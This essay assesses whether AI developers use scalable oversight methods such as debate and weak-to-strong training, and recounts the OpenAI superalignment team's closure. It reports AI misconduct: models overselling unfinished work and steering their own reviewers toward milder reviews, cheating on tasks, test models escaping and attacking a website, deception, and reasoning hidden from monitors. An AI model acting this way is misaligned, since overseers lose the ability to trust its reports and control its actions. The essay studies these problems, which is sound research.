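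Wen and colleagues then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method estimates which labels are wrong by comparing them with the strong model's own preferences, and it had recovered 78% of the gap in the small experiment. In production it improved the result by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspect they had not found a good way to draw out Sonnet's preferences, so a better attempt might succeed. Still, this negative result is the most direct evidence about production training for any of the four methods.

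A related method uses written criticism from the weak supervisor in place of labels. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model criticises a strong model's answers, and the strong model revises them. Training uses only criticism that was relevant and led to a correct revision. This filter requires a known answer, so the method as published would not work on questions nobody can answer.

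In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) address an easier problem, in which experts can judge the work but have time for only a small part of it. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan alignment experiments. They trained each model against an AI judge, collected expert comments on the model's latest answers, retrained the judge on these comments and repeated the process. Claude Opus models stood in for the human experts.

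The ceiling in this study is the result when the expert scores every answer. Training with the cheap judge alone recovered 8% of the possible gain for stories and 39% for experiment plans. Retraining the judge on expert comments recovered about 80% for stories with up to a twentieth of the expert's work, and the full gain for experiment plans with a tenth. The written comments mattered because judges that learned only from the expert's scores were easier to exploit.

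This could be very useful to a firm that pays lawyers or doctors by the hour, but it is scalable oversight only in the 2016 sense. The expert was more capable than the model being trained, so the experiment shows how to use good judgement more efficiently, not how to supervise a model without it.

### How ready the methods are

A method may go unused because nobody has shown that it would improve a product or make it safer, or because firms have ignored good evidence that it would. On the published results, the second explanation doesn't clearly apply to any of the four methods as a way of supervising work beyond human ability.

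Iterated amplification and the full version of recursive reward modelling are the furthest from production. Experiments with AI critics have tested one level of help, and we don't yet know whether mistakes stay small over several levels. A firm would learn more from running a sandwiching test with three or four levels than from improving the critic at the first level.

Debate is ready for large experiments on tasks without an answer key. Firms have little reason to use it for mathematics, because training on the correct answers cost less and gave better results. The natural next test is a subject such as medical advice, where the judge cannot look up the answer but specialists could grade the outcome later. The theory suggests starting with questions that rest on many independent pieces of evidence, and postponing those that require long chains of reasoning until debaters can reliably find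 a single faulty step.

Adding one short critique before an AI judge gives its score, a small part of debate, is the closest thing to a proven but unused method. It helped in three of the five pairs that Elasky and colleagues tested, and Kenton and colleagues showed that a similar arrangement withstands training. A developer could try it on existing AI feedback systems at modest cost, after checking that the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers.

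Weak-to-strong generalisation is not ready for practical use, since it made no clear difference in its one reported trial on a production system. Ye and Benton's approach is closer than any of the four, but a firm using it would still need experts who can recognise good work.

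## Whether developers use the beyond-human methods, and why

Bodkin and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that there was no documented case of a leading AI developer using debate or a similar protocol in production. They say this in one sentence while introducing a different proposal, so it is weaker evidence than a systematic survey would be. But writing by researchers at three leading developers is consistent with the claim.

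Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that people had mostly discussed scalable oversight in "theoretical, rather than practical, terms". At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues said that CriticGPT had not been suitable for practical deployment. At Google DeepMind, Kenton and colleagues called their debate experiment an early step, and said the most critical open question was whether its benefits carry over to tasks without a known answer. These statements don't rule out production use, but the writers would probably have worded them differently if their employers' main models already depended on the methods. The statements are therefore stronger evidence against such use than a lack of published reports would be.

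### The nearest things to production use

OpenAI's code reviewer, which checks every pull request at the company, is the best candidate for a counterexample. In her talk about it, Trębacz calls the work "scalable oversight in practice", meaning that people's ability to verify code should grow as fast as AI's ability to produce it. The reviewer resembles one level of recursive reward modelling, in which an AI assistant helps a person judge another model's work.

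However, the reviewer advises programmers and does not reward a model. According to Trębacz and colleagues, the separate checks that OpenAI uses in training can draw on extra information about the task, so they don't have to guess what the programmer wanted. That makes the job easier than supervising work beyond human ability. Trębacz and colleagues also found that as they cut the reviewer's thinking time, the share of known faults it found fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code, which suggests that AI-written code is harder to review.

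Debate may already influence commercial models indirectly, through the data that developers buy. Scale AI has models debate the answers to expert-level reasoning problems as a check on its human labellers. It says this can catch 82% of the wrong answers in its most advanced data set, compared with 23% for a single model. These are a vendor's own figures, and experts can determine the correct answers to these problems.

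In another experiment, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 fix alignment failures in a stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 from before most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours. The best one used just over 2,000 training examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. The experiment resembles weak-to-strong supervision of a commercial model, except that the researchers could use alignment scores to tell whether each solution had worked. It therefore does not show how a weaker supervisor would manage without a trustworthy score.

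| Case | Closest method | Status | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's code reviewer | Recursive reward modelling, one level | In daily use | Programmers can usually confirm a fault once they see it |
| Scale AI's checks on labels | Debate, without training the debaters | In use at a data supplier | Experts can settle the answers |
| Anthropic's trial on Claude Sonnet 4 | Weak-to-strong generalisation | One trial with production training systems | No clear improvement |
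| Claude Sonnet 5 repairing Opus 4.8 | Weak-to-strong generalisation, loosely | Experiment | Alignment scores measured success |
| Google DeepMind's debate training | Debate | Experiment | Mathematics problems with known answers |

The first two rows show that firms do use parts of these methods when the parts help people with work they could check anyway.

### How much silence proves

A developer might use one of the methods without saying so. How far its silence should lower anyone's estimate depends on how likely the developer would be to disclose such a thing. If u is the estimated chance of use before looking, and d is the chance that a developer using the method would say so, the chance of use given silence is:

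u × (1 − d) / (u × (1 − d) + 1 − u)

Suppose we initially estimate a 20% chance that a developer uses the method, and the developer has not disclosed using it. If a developer using the method would disclose it nine times in ten, the estimate falls to about 2%. It falls to 11% if the developer would disclose it half the time, and only to 18% if the developer would disclose it one time in ten.

Companies are probably more likely to disclose some methods than others. A company that had trained its main model with debate could present this as a safety achievement, so silence is some evidence that companies haven't done so. A company that had only added a short critique before its AI judge gives a score might not mention it. Silence is therefore poor evidence about whether companies use this part of debate, although it is the part with the best experimental support.

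### A forecast from 2024

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, with 31 papers, was about "enhancing human feedback", followed by 19 papers on interpreting what happens inside models.

The group includes RLHF and AI feedback as well as debate and iterated amplification, so it merges the two things that optimists and critics disagree about. Delaney and colleagues even cite OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments as an example of AI feedback. The total would be 31 papers whether 25 were about RLHF and six about debate or the reverse, so it doesn't prove that firms invest heavily in scalable oversight.

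Delaney and colleagues' forecast is more useful than their count. They expected companies to concentrate on techniques that were ready to use, such as RLHF, because these would produce results sooner and more reliably than speculative ones such as debate. They also thought debate and iterated amplification would improve a company's reputation less, since neither could yet make a chatbot behave better.

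Production training has gone as forecast. Constitutions, rubrics and generative reward models all extend the methods that were ready in 2024. The forecast was fairly safe, because developers had already built RLHF into their chatbots. It is harder to assess for research. Google DeepMind has since trained a Gemini model with debate, and the team responsible plans to continue, while Anthropic has tried a weak-to-strong method on its production systems. Neither example contradicts the forecast, which was about where companies would concentrate. Assessing it properly would require counting the papers published since July 2024 on RLHF and AI feedback and comparing that total with the number on beyond-human methods.

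### Why the methods stay in research

The simplest explanation is that the methods don't work well enough yet, and the debate experiment supports this. Kenton and colleagues had to limit the length of critiques. They also found that some natural variants, such as allowing a draw or using a critic that did not train alongside the solver, were no better than an AI judge alone.

They also trained critics with the correct answers, to see how much a critic could learn. A critic trained to classify solutions as right or wrong learned to do so accurately, but one trained to convince the judge of the truth improved only slowly. A model may therefore recognise a wrong answer and still fail to persuade a weaker judge, which is the situation debate is supposed to handle. Kenton and colleagues expect the judge to have more trouble on subjective questions, where it cannot use a calculation to tell a sound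 argument from a merely persuasive one.

Cost is a weaker explanation. Debate makes training slower and more complicated. To keep training stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, to a quarter of its usual value. They used one model as both solver and critic, and say that separate models would double the memory needed. But they explain in their announcement that they discard the critic after training and keep only the solver's first answer. Serving a customer then costs no more than before. Debate therefore adds to what Leike calls the development tax, but need not add to what he calls the performance tax.

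Firms may also be managing without the methods because ordinary feedback generalises well. Google's Gemini 1.5, released in 2024, could answer questions about texts of more than a million tokens. Having labellers read a new text of that length for every label would have been too expensive, yet Google reported using RLHF. Alignment researchers debated whether this was good or bad news. Perhaps people had labelled answers about texts they already knew, and the model had learned from this to answer questions about other texts. Or perhaps developers had neglected scalable oversight, or had found it unworkable or too expensive.

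The first reading is plausible, and a few very careful labels might extend it considerably. Suppose a developer needs only 1,000 labels on long texts because the model has already learned from many short ones. A $2 million budget would allow $2,000 per label, or ten hours of an experienced engineer's time at $200 an hour. Someone with ten hours to judge one answer would almost certainly ask another model for help, which is a simple form of recursive reward modelling. Developers could therefore start using the method in production without calling it by that name.

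In Ye and Benton's experiments, a judge did well after an expert had commented on a small share of the answers, which suggests that so few labels could be enough. But there is no warning when generalisation stops working. A model that had learned to hide its real aims could answer well wherever people check and badly elsewhere, and more labels on the checkable work would not reveal this.

The remaining explanation is secrecy. Delaney and colleagues point out that research on safe development can also make models more capable, so a company that publishes it may help its competitors. Their count leaves out unpublished work, which they call a potentially significant limitation. Companies do keep some details to themselves. Kenton and colleagues, for example, published their debate protocol but trained with a private algorithm on a private set of problems.

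Secret use of these methods would support the optimists' case, since a company usually hides a training method because it is worth money. But the optimists cannot count secret use as evidence while it stays secret. Companies have also published a lot about debate, critique and weak-to-strong methods, including the failed trial on Sonnet 4, which makes secret use less likely.

Firms probably haven't adopted debate because it isn't ready, and they probably haven't pursued it more urgently because their models have so far generalised well enough from existing supervision. If so, firms will want better supervision when that generalisation starts to fail in ways that cost them money.

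### Work that looks better than it is

There are signs that this has begun. In an April 2026 Redwood Research essay on misaligned models, Ryan Greenblatt describes giving long, difficult jobs to Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. In one case, he asked Opus 4.5 to change how a program handled several tasks at once. It wrote new versions of most of the functions, but the program kept using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested had not changed. The model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually made the change, it said it had not.

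AI reviewers caught many such problems, but Greenblatt found four weaknesses in them:

- A model that launched its own reviewer sometimes gave it instructions that led to a milder review.
- Misleading write-ups convinced some reviewers, occasionally even when he had told them to look for that very kind of cheating.
- Reviewers' ratings could be a poor guide to real progress, partly because work that involved cheating looked better.
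- Reviewers often missed cheating unless he told them to look for it.

One would expect an AI judge to have these faults when it is used as a source of reward. Greenblatt suspects that poor grading of hard-to-check tasks during training caused much of the behaviour. He also noticed that reviewers were somewhat worse at judging a project when the system doing the work had run its own regular reviews. Presumably the system had adapted its work to what reviewers accept.

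He estimates that prompts and checks designed for each problem removed about 80% of one and 50% of another. This took his own judgement, so a general-purpose fix would have removed less.

His evidence is informal, and his way of using the models brings out their faults. He often leaves agents to run unsupervised on work near the limit of their ability. He expects people who work closely with a model on ordinary programming to see far fewer problems. Some people told him that OpenAI's Codex oversells its work less. He also finds it hard to say how much of what he saw was misalignment rather than lack of ability.

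### How firms might fix it

Greenblatt expects companies to try to reduce overselling because it is bad for business. He describes four ways they might succeed, each of which would affect AI safety research differently. Much of that research is very hard to check.

| What companies might do | Likely effect on hard-to-check safety research |
|---|---|
| Buy better labels and data for tasks that are fairly easy to verify | Perhaps little |
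| Concentrate AI research on easily measured targets | None |
| Use methods like scalable oversight on tasks where people mostly agree | Some help, but not enough to hand the research over to AI |
| Rely on general techniques that make good behaviour carry over to new tasks | Probably solves most of the problem, unless the models are scheming |

Developers already do the first of these on a large scale, as their spending on expert labels shows. Anthropic's repair of Opus 4.8 resembles the second, because it used alignment scores as the target. OpenAI's code reviewer is close to the third.

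Greenblatt thinks commercial incentives will help but will not be enough, because companies can sell a lot of AI work without a model that does confusing conceptual research well on its own. He thinks people will eventually need such a model, for example to work out how to align systems far more capable than themselves. He therefore advises safety researchers to leave the problem of ordinary overselling in software work to the companies and study the hardest cases. But he is not confident of this, and thinks companies could fail to fix even problems that would be profitable to fix.

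### Whether automated research will force the issue

Optimists reasonably reply that AI companies themselves increasingly rely on AI work that is hard to check. Bodkin and colleagues report Anthropic's estimate that by August 2026 Claude led 26% of the company's research and development, meaning it completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised. They also quote an OpenAI researcher who says he has no real choice but to have a second copy of the company's model read what the first produced. A company that relies on its models this way loses time and computing power whenever one oversells an experiment, so it has a direct reason to pay for better supervision.

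Kenton and colleagues expect AI judges to become more important for a similar reason. A single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, far too many for a person to judge quickly. They expect each generation of models to provide the reward for training the next, while people design the rules of the debate and audit the results. If they are right, reward hacking will become a bigger commercial problem, and debate is a possible remedy.

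Anthropic suggests it could also use weak-to-strong methods to train automated researchers to judge vaguer matters, such as whether a research project has a sensible scope.

Greenblatt agrees that companies will have to fix many of these faults before AI can fully take over capabilities research. The disagreement is about whether the fixes will carry over to safety research. Suppose a company trains a model to choose promising experiments, using the results of past experiments as the reward. The model could become excellent at choosing experiments that produce results within a month without getting any better at judging a plan for controlling a system that nobody has built yet. Researchers could test for this by training a judge only on questions whose answers later become known, then having specialists compare its reasoning with other judges' on questions that remain open.

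Companies can also respond to the pressure by supervising less. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has said that Anthropic is at the third step of his scale of AI adoption. Bodkin and colleagues describe this step as automated development with automatic reviews as a safeguard, where people intervene only for exceptions. This may be sensible for software whose faults soon become obvious. But a shortage of human attention doesn't by itself create demand for debate or iterated amplification, because a company can accept more risk without immediate consequences. The reply from automated research is therefore stronger for mistakes that slow the company down than for those that do damage only years later.

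### Greenblatt's forecasts so far

Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that by April 2027 the behaviour he had seen would be much rarer, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using AI, and a 45% chance that it would be almost completely gone. Both forecasts are about tasks as hard for future models as his were for Opus 4.6, so a newer model handling his original tasks well would not be enough to confirm them.

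The evidence from later models is mixed. In a risk report, Anthropic says that Claude Mythos Preview appears to be its best-aligned model to date but can still take concerning actions to get around obstacles. Greenblatt had earlier guessed, drawing on Anthropic's published assessments, that the model would be somewhat but not hugely better behaved. He noted that when given an impossible task and clearly told not to cheat, it still cheated about 20% of the time, much as earlier models had.

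OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is clearer evidence against rapid improvement. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76* reports that METR, a testing organisation, caught the model cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same environment. This makes the 45% forecast look somewhat optimistic. But this is one model from a different company, and METR's finding covers only software tasks. The work Greenblatt had in mind ranged from projects that are fairly easy to check to research that takes judgement to assess.

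He also predicted, with more confidence, that similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking the work is about as hard as doing it. Counting instances of cheating on software tasks cannot test this. To test it, specialists would have to spend days examining work that a model had described as finished, then record how often they disagreed with its description and with each other.

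## The fate of OpenAI's superalignment team

OpenAI's superalignment team, which lasted from July 2023 to May 2024, is the best-known case of a company funding research on how to supervise AI that surpasses humans and then stopping. Its closure counts against the optimists' forecast that commercial pressure will lead companies to fund such research, but it is weaker evidence than it first appears because the team had lost its main protector in a boardroom fight and rival companies continued similar work.

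### From launch to closure

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike gave themselves four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning AI systems much smarter than people. They expected RLHF to fail on such systems.

The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then use vast amounts of computing power to let it continue the research. To train it on work that people struggle to evaluate, they proposed using AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems. They also wanted to learn how models generalise from tasks people can supervise to tasks they can't, and to test their methods by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether the methods caught them. OpenAI said this work was in addition to making current products such as ChatGPT safer, so the team's job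 was clearly to supervise AI systems more capable than humans, not to make labelling cheaper.

Most of OpenAI's existing alignment team joined the superalignment team, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023). OpenAI also pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligent AI.

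In December 2023 the team published its best-known paper, the first experiments on weak-to-strong generalisation. Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other in May 2024. Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that OpenAI then told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs. The CriticGPT paper, with Leike among its authors, came out in June, after the team had been disbanded.

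Leike said publicly that he resigned because he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He also said his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Sutskever made no such complaint and said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AI. However, people leaving OpenAI at the time risked losing their shares if they criticised it, so friendly farewells are weak evidence of what they thought. Altman said OpenAI had never enforced that rule and was changing it.

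About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team got its chips through the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. When the team asked for more between reviews, senior managers routinely refused. One source said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas. The sources were anonymous, but Leike's public complaint supports their account.

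OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, replied to Leike's posts, thanking him and saying that OpenAI needed to keep improving its safety work as the stakes rose. They put much more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical work about future ones.

### What the 20% could have meant

One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20%. The figure might have meant 20% each year, 5% a year for four years, or 1–2% a year at first with most of the compute in the fourth year. The table uses a hypothetical total of 10,000 chips secured by July 2023 and counts compute in chip-years (one chip running for a year).

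| Reading of the pledge | Chips in the first year | Chip-years over four years | Chip-years due by the closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% each year | 2,000 | 8,000 | About 1,740 |
| 5% a year | 500 | 2,000 | About 430 |
| 1% a year for three years, then 17% | 100 | 2,000 | About 87 |

By the time the team closed, OpenAI would have owed it 20 times as much compute on the first reading as on the last. The sources' main claim, that the team never got close to 20%, is enough to show that OpenAI broke the pledge only on the first reading, because a team receiving exactly 5% a year would also have been far below 20%. Kahn gives no figure for what the team received, so the allocation may or may not have been on schedule under the other two readings.

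The refused requests are better evidence of OpenAI's priorities because they don't depend on how anyone reads the pledge. OpenAI could say it had planned to provide most of what it promised towards the end of the pledge period, but it closed the team in the first year, before the team could have received that share.

The pledge was also narrower than many people assumed. It covered a share of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, not what it bought later. If the company's compute doubled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would be 10% of the total in the second year and 2.5% in the fourth. OpenAI promised the compute for work on superintelligence alignment, to which it expected "many teams to contribute", so compute used by other teams could count too. It couldn't fairly count compute used to make ChatGPT safer, because it had described that as separate work.

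### Why OpenAI closed the team

Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, argues that the best explanation for the team's disbanding is that OpenAI had stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously. He doubts that the team had become unnecessary, either because OpenAI had learned to make any AI safe or because it no longer expected to build anything dangerous, since Sutskever and Leike could then easily have moved to well-paid work on making models more capable instead of leaving the company. He also considers an honest disagreement about the risks as a possible explanation, but thinks it would still have been irresponsible for OpenAI to disband the team within a year of calling the danger existential.

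Salib argues convincingly that the team had not finished its job, but his explanation of why the leadership closed it is less convincing because he says little about Sutskever's position inside the company. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman. Sutskever voted for the dismissal and told Altman the news. Staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. Kahn's sources said the team had lost the only member with enough influence to get compute for it.

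The boardroom crisis of November 2023 probably worsened a compute shortage that the team already had. Five sources told Kahn that the shortage got worse after the crisis, which implies that there was some shortage before it, and another said the team had been short from the start. The original shortage most likely arose because product teams and other researchers wanted the same chips.

The closure also fits the forecast by Delaney and colleagues that companies would concentrate on safety techniques that were ready to use. In 2024, OpenAI's models mostly did work that people could judge, perhaps with some help, so the company had little to gain commercially from a method for supervising much smarter systems. The case is fairly good evidence that a firm may not keep paying for such research before it needs the results, but much weaker evidence about what the firm will do once people can no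 longer judge its models' work.

### Where the work went

OpenAI said it was moving the remaining staff to other teams, and Goldman and Kahn relay a Bloomberg report that it would fold the team's work into its broader research. Some of that work continued, since the research on AI critics led to OpenAI's code reviewer. But many safety researchers left. In August, Fortune (2024) reported that only about 16 people remained of the roughly 30 who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI whose general abilities roughly match people's. The count came from Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit because he lost trust in OpenAI's leaders, and it included people outside the superalignment team.

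Leike joined Anthropic later in May 2024 and said his new team would work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalisation and automated alignment research. Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk, lists him as head of alignment there, though this may be out of date. Anthropic's experiment with nine AI agents working on the weak-to-strong problem is close to what Leike and Sutskever proposed in 2023. Google DeepMind has also trained a Gemini model with debate. Commercial funding for the field therefore continued after OpenAI closed its team.

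The two rivals' spending is harder to estimate. The nine agents cost Anthropic very little to run, but that excludes the researchers' salaries and the later trial on Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's spending is also ambiguous evidence of market demand, because the company presents safety as part of its purpose and might pay for this research even if it expected no return.

### OpenAI's later reorganisations

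OpenAI has since broken up or reorganized several other groups. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* describes a pattern of disbandments, but the groups had different jobs.

| Group | Main job | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Aligning systems much smarter than people | Closed in May 2024 |
| AGI Readiness | Advising on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for AGI | Closed in October 2024 |
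| Mission Alignment | Promoting OpenAI's stated mission | Closed in early 2026 |
| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models | Reported closed in July 2026, which OpenAI denies |

Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* says OpenAI created the seven-person Mission Alignment group to promote its mission of making AGI benefit everyone. The Next Web calls the group the successor to superalignment, which seems doubtful given that purpose. The group's closure is poor evidence about demand for technical oversight research.

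Accounts differ on whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, but they agree that it divided the team's work by subject. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team and given its work to senior staff elsewhere. OpenAI replied that the team still existed, with separate leaders for areas such as cybersecurity and biology who all reported to its head of safety. The team tested for dangerous abilities, which is a different task from supervising work that people cannot judge.

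In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who had earlier led DeepMind's work on Sparrow. She was already OpenAI's head of alignment, according to WIRED, so the company still had a senior manager for alignment work two years after closing the superalignment team. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left after the reorganisation. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists other departures that summer, including that of Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams.

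OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the new arrangement would give safety researchers an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models. Critics reply that a safety team inside the research division has less power to delay a product. Both could be right. Oversight methods are useful only if they become part of training, which favours Chen's arrangement. But superalignment's trouble getting chips shows what can happen when a team depends on managers with other priorities.

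### Paying for monitoring

OpenAI's spending on more immediate oversight rose sharply in 2026, after models it was testing escaped from their test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release, kept its largest planned training run on hold and expanded its monitoring.

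Detectors in the new system first check a model's internal activity at every token. They pass suspicious cases to more powerful AI investigators, which read the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. The system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If the problem is a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

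OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as running the models it monitors. The figure resembles the 2023 pledge, but that pledge was a share of the company's compute. If running the monitored models used 30% of the company's compute, for example, monitoring them would use another 6%.

Monitoring at this scale is scalable oversight in the 2016 sense, since people could never read so much activity themselves. Its main targets are acts such as data theft, which a person can recognise once a monitor flags them. OpenAI could not use it to judge whether a model's plan for aligning its successor was sound.

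OpenAI also slowed its most advanced work, though it put some of the capacity to other uses. On 7 August, it found early evidence that its Astra models might have critical hacking abilities and restricted them to more secure systems. In the following week, the number of chips allocated to Astra models fell by 59.2%, while the number allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

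### What OpenAI's chief scientist expects

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the optimists some of their best evidence in *An Alien Mind* (2026). He expects general AI progress to be increasingly limited by how far developers can trust their monitoring. If he is right, better oversight would let a company train and sell better models sooner, giving it a strong commercial reason to pay for oversight. He also says that progress on alignment has been closely tied to general progress in AI, with RLHF as one example.

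Pachocki describes only two kinds of alignment training in practical use. In one, a judge, usually an AI, rewards a model for following a written specification or constitution. In the other, developers rely on what the model learned from its original training text, for instance by adding data that encourages good behaviour. Neither resembles debate or iterated amplification. Pachocki considers the first method effective on average but brittle, because it depends on how many situations the supervision covers. He also calls for mandatory safety standards enforced by outside auditors, governments or international bodies, so he evidently doesn't expect commercial incentives to be enough.

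OpenAI is still pursuing the superalignment team's central goal, but as part of a broader project. In 2023 the company wanted to build an automated alignment researcher and solve the core problems of alignment by July 2027. It now plans to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". Alignment is one of several uses for this researcher, which OpenAI also wants for making models more capable. Its commercial value makes funding more secure. But training it to do good alignment research still requires a way to judge such research, which was the problem OpenAI had hired the team to solve.

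### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception, and that it would go beyond its instructions without checking back. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

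OpenAI's decision not to release a model it had already described as state-of-the-art is good evidence of demand for testing, since it would hardly have done this if it put no value on the results. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how the company has since let Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce assess its alignment, safeguards and monitoring from the inside. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and says developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it.

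Strict tests can also create demand for oversight research, because a company that fails one needs a way to pass the next. OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $40 billion by August 2026. If shelving a model costs 1% of that, or $400 million, a method that cut the chance of failure from 20% to 10% would be worth $40 million per model. The company would have the same incentive to buy a method that merely taught models to hide their deception from the tests, unless it could tell the two methods apart.

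Existing tests could find the faults in GPT-6.1, so the case shows no particular need for supervision beyond what humans can provide. OpenAI might still have needed better training methods to fix the faults. Clearer evidence of a need for such supervision would be a company holding back a model because nobody could tell whether its work was sound.

### What staff fear

In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources who described unreleased models at both companies as far more powerful than the public ones and very hard to control in internal tests. They said that researchers had not found a technical solution. The most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. One researcher expected that models smarter than people would be able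 to trick them, and that many existing safety methods would then stop working.

This is the problem OpenAI set up the superalignment team to solve, and the report is good evidence that many staff see a need for a solution. It is much weaker evidence of commercial demand, because the worried staff may not control the budgets. Some told Mills they feared executives would put profits before safety. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. In Mills's account, neither company mentioned more money or staff for research on supervising such models.

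Mills describes a debate among staff about whether to reserve future models for internal use or stop training new ones. Stopping would reduce the need for new oversight methods, at least for a while. A company that reserved its strongest models for internal use would still need such methods, because it would probably use the models for AI research, much of which is hard to check. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".
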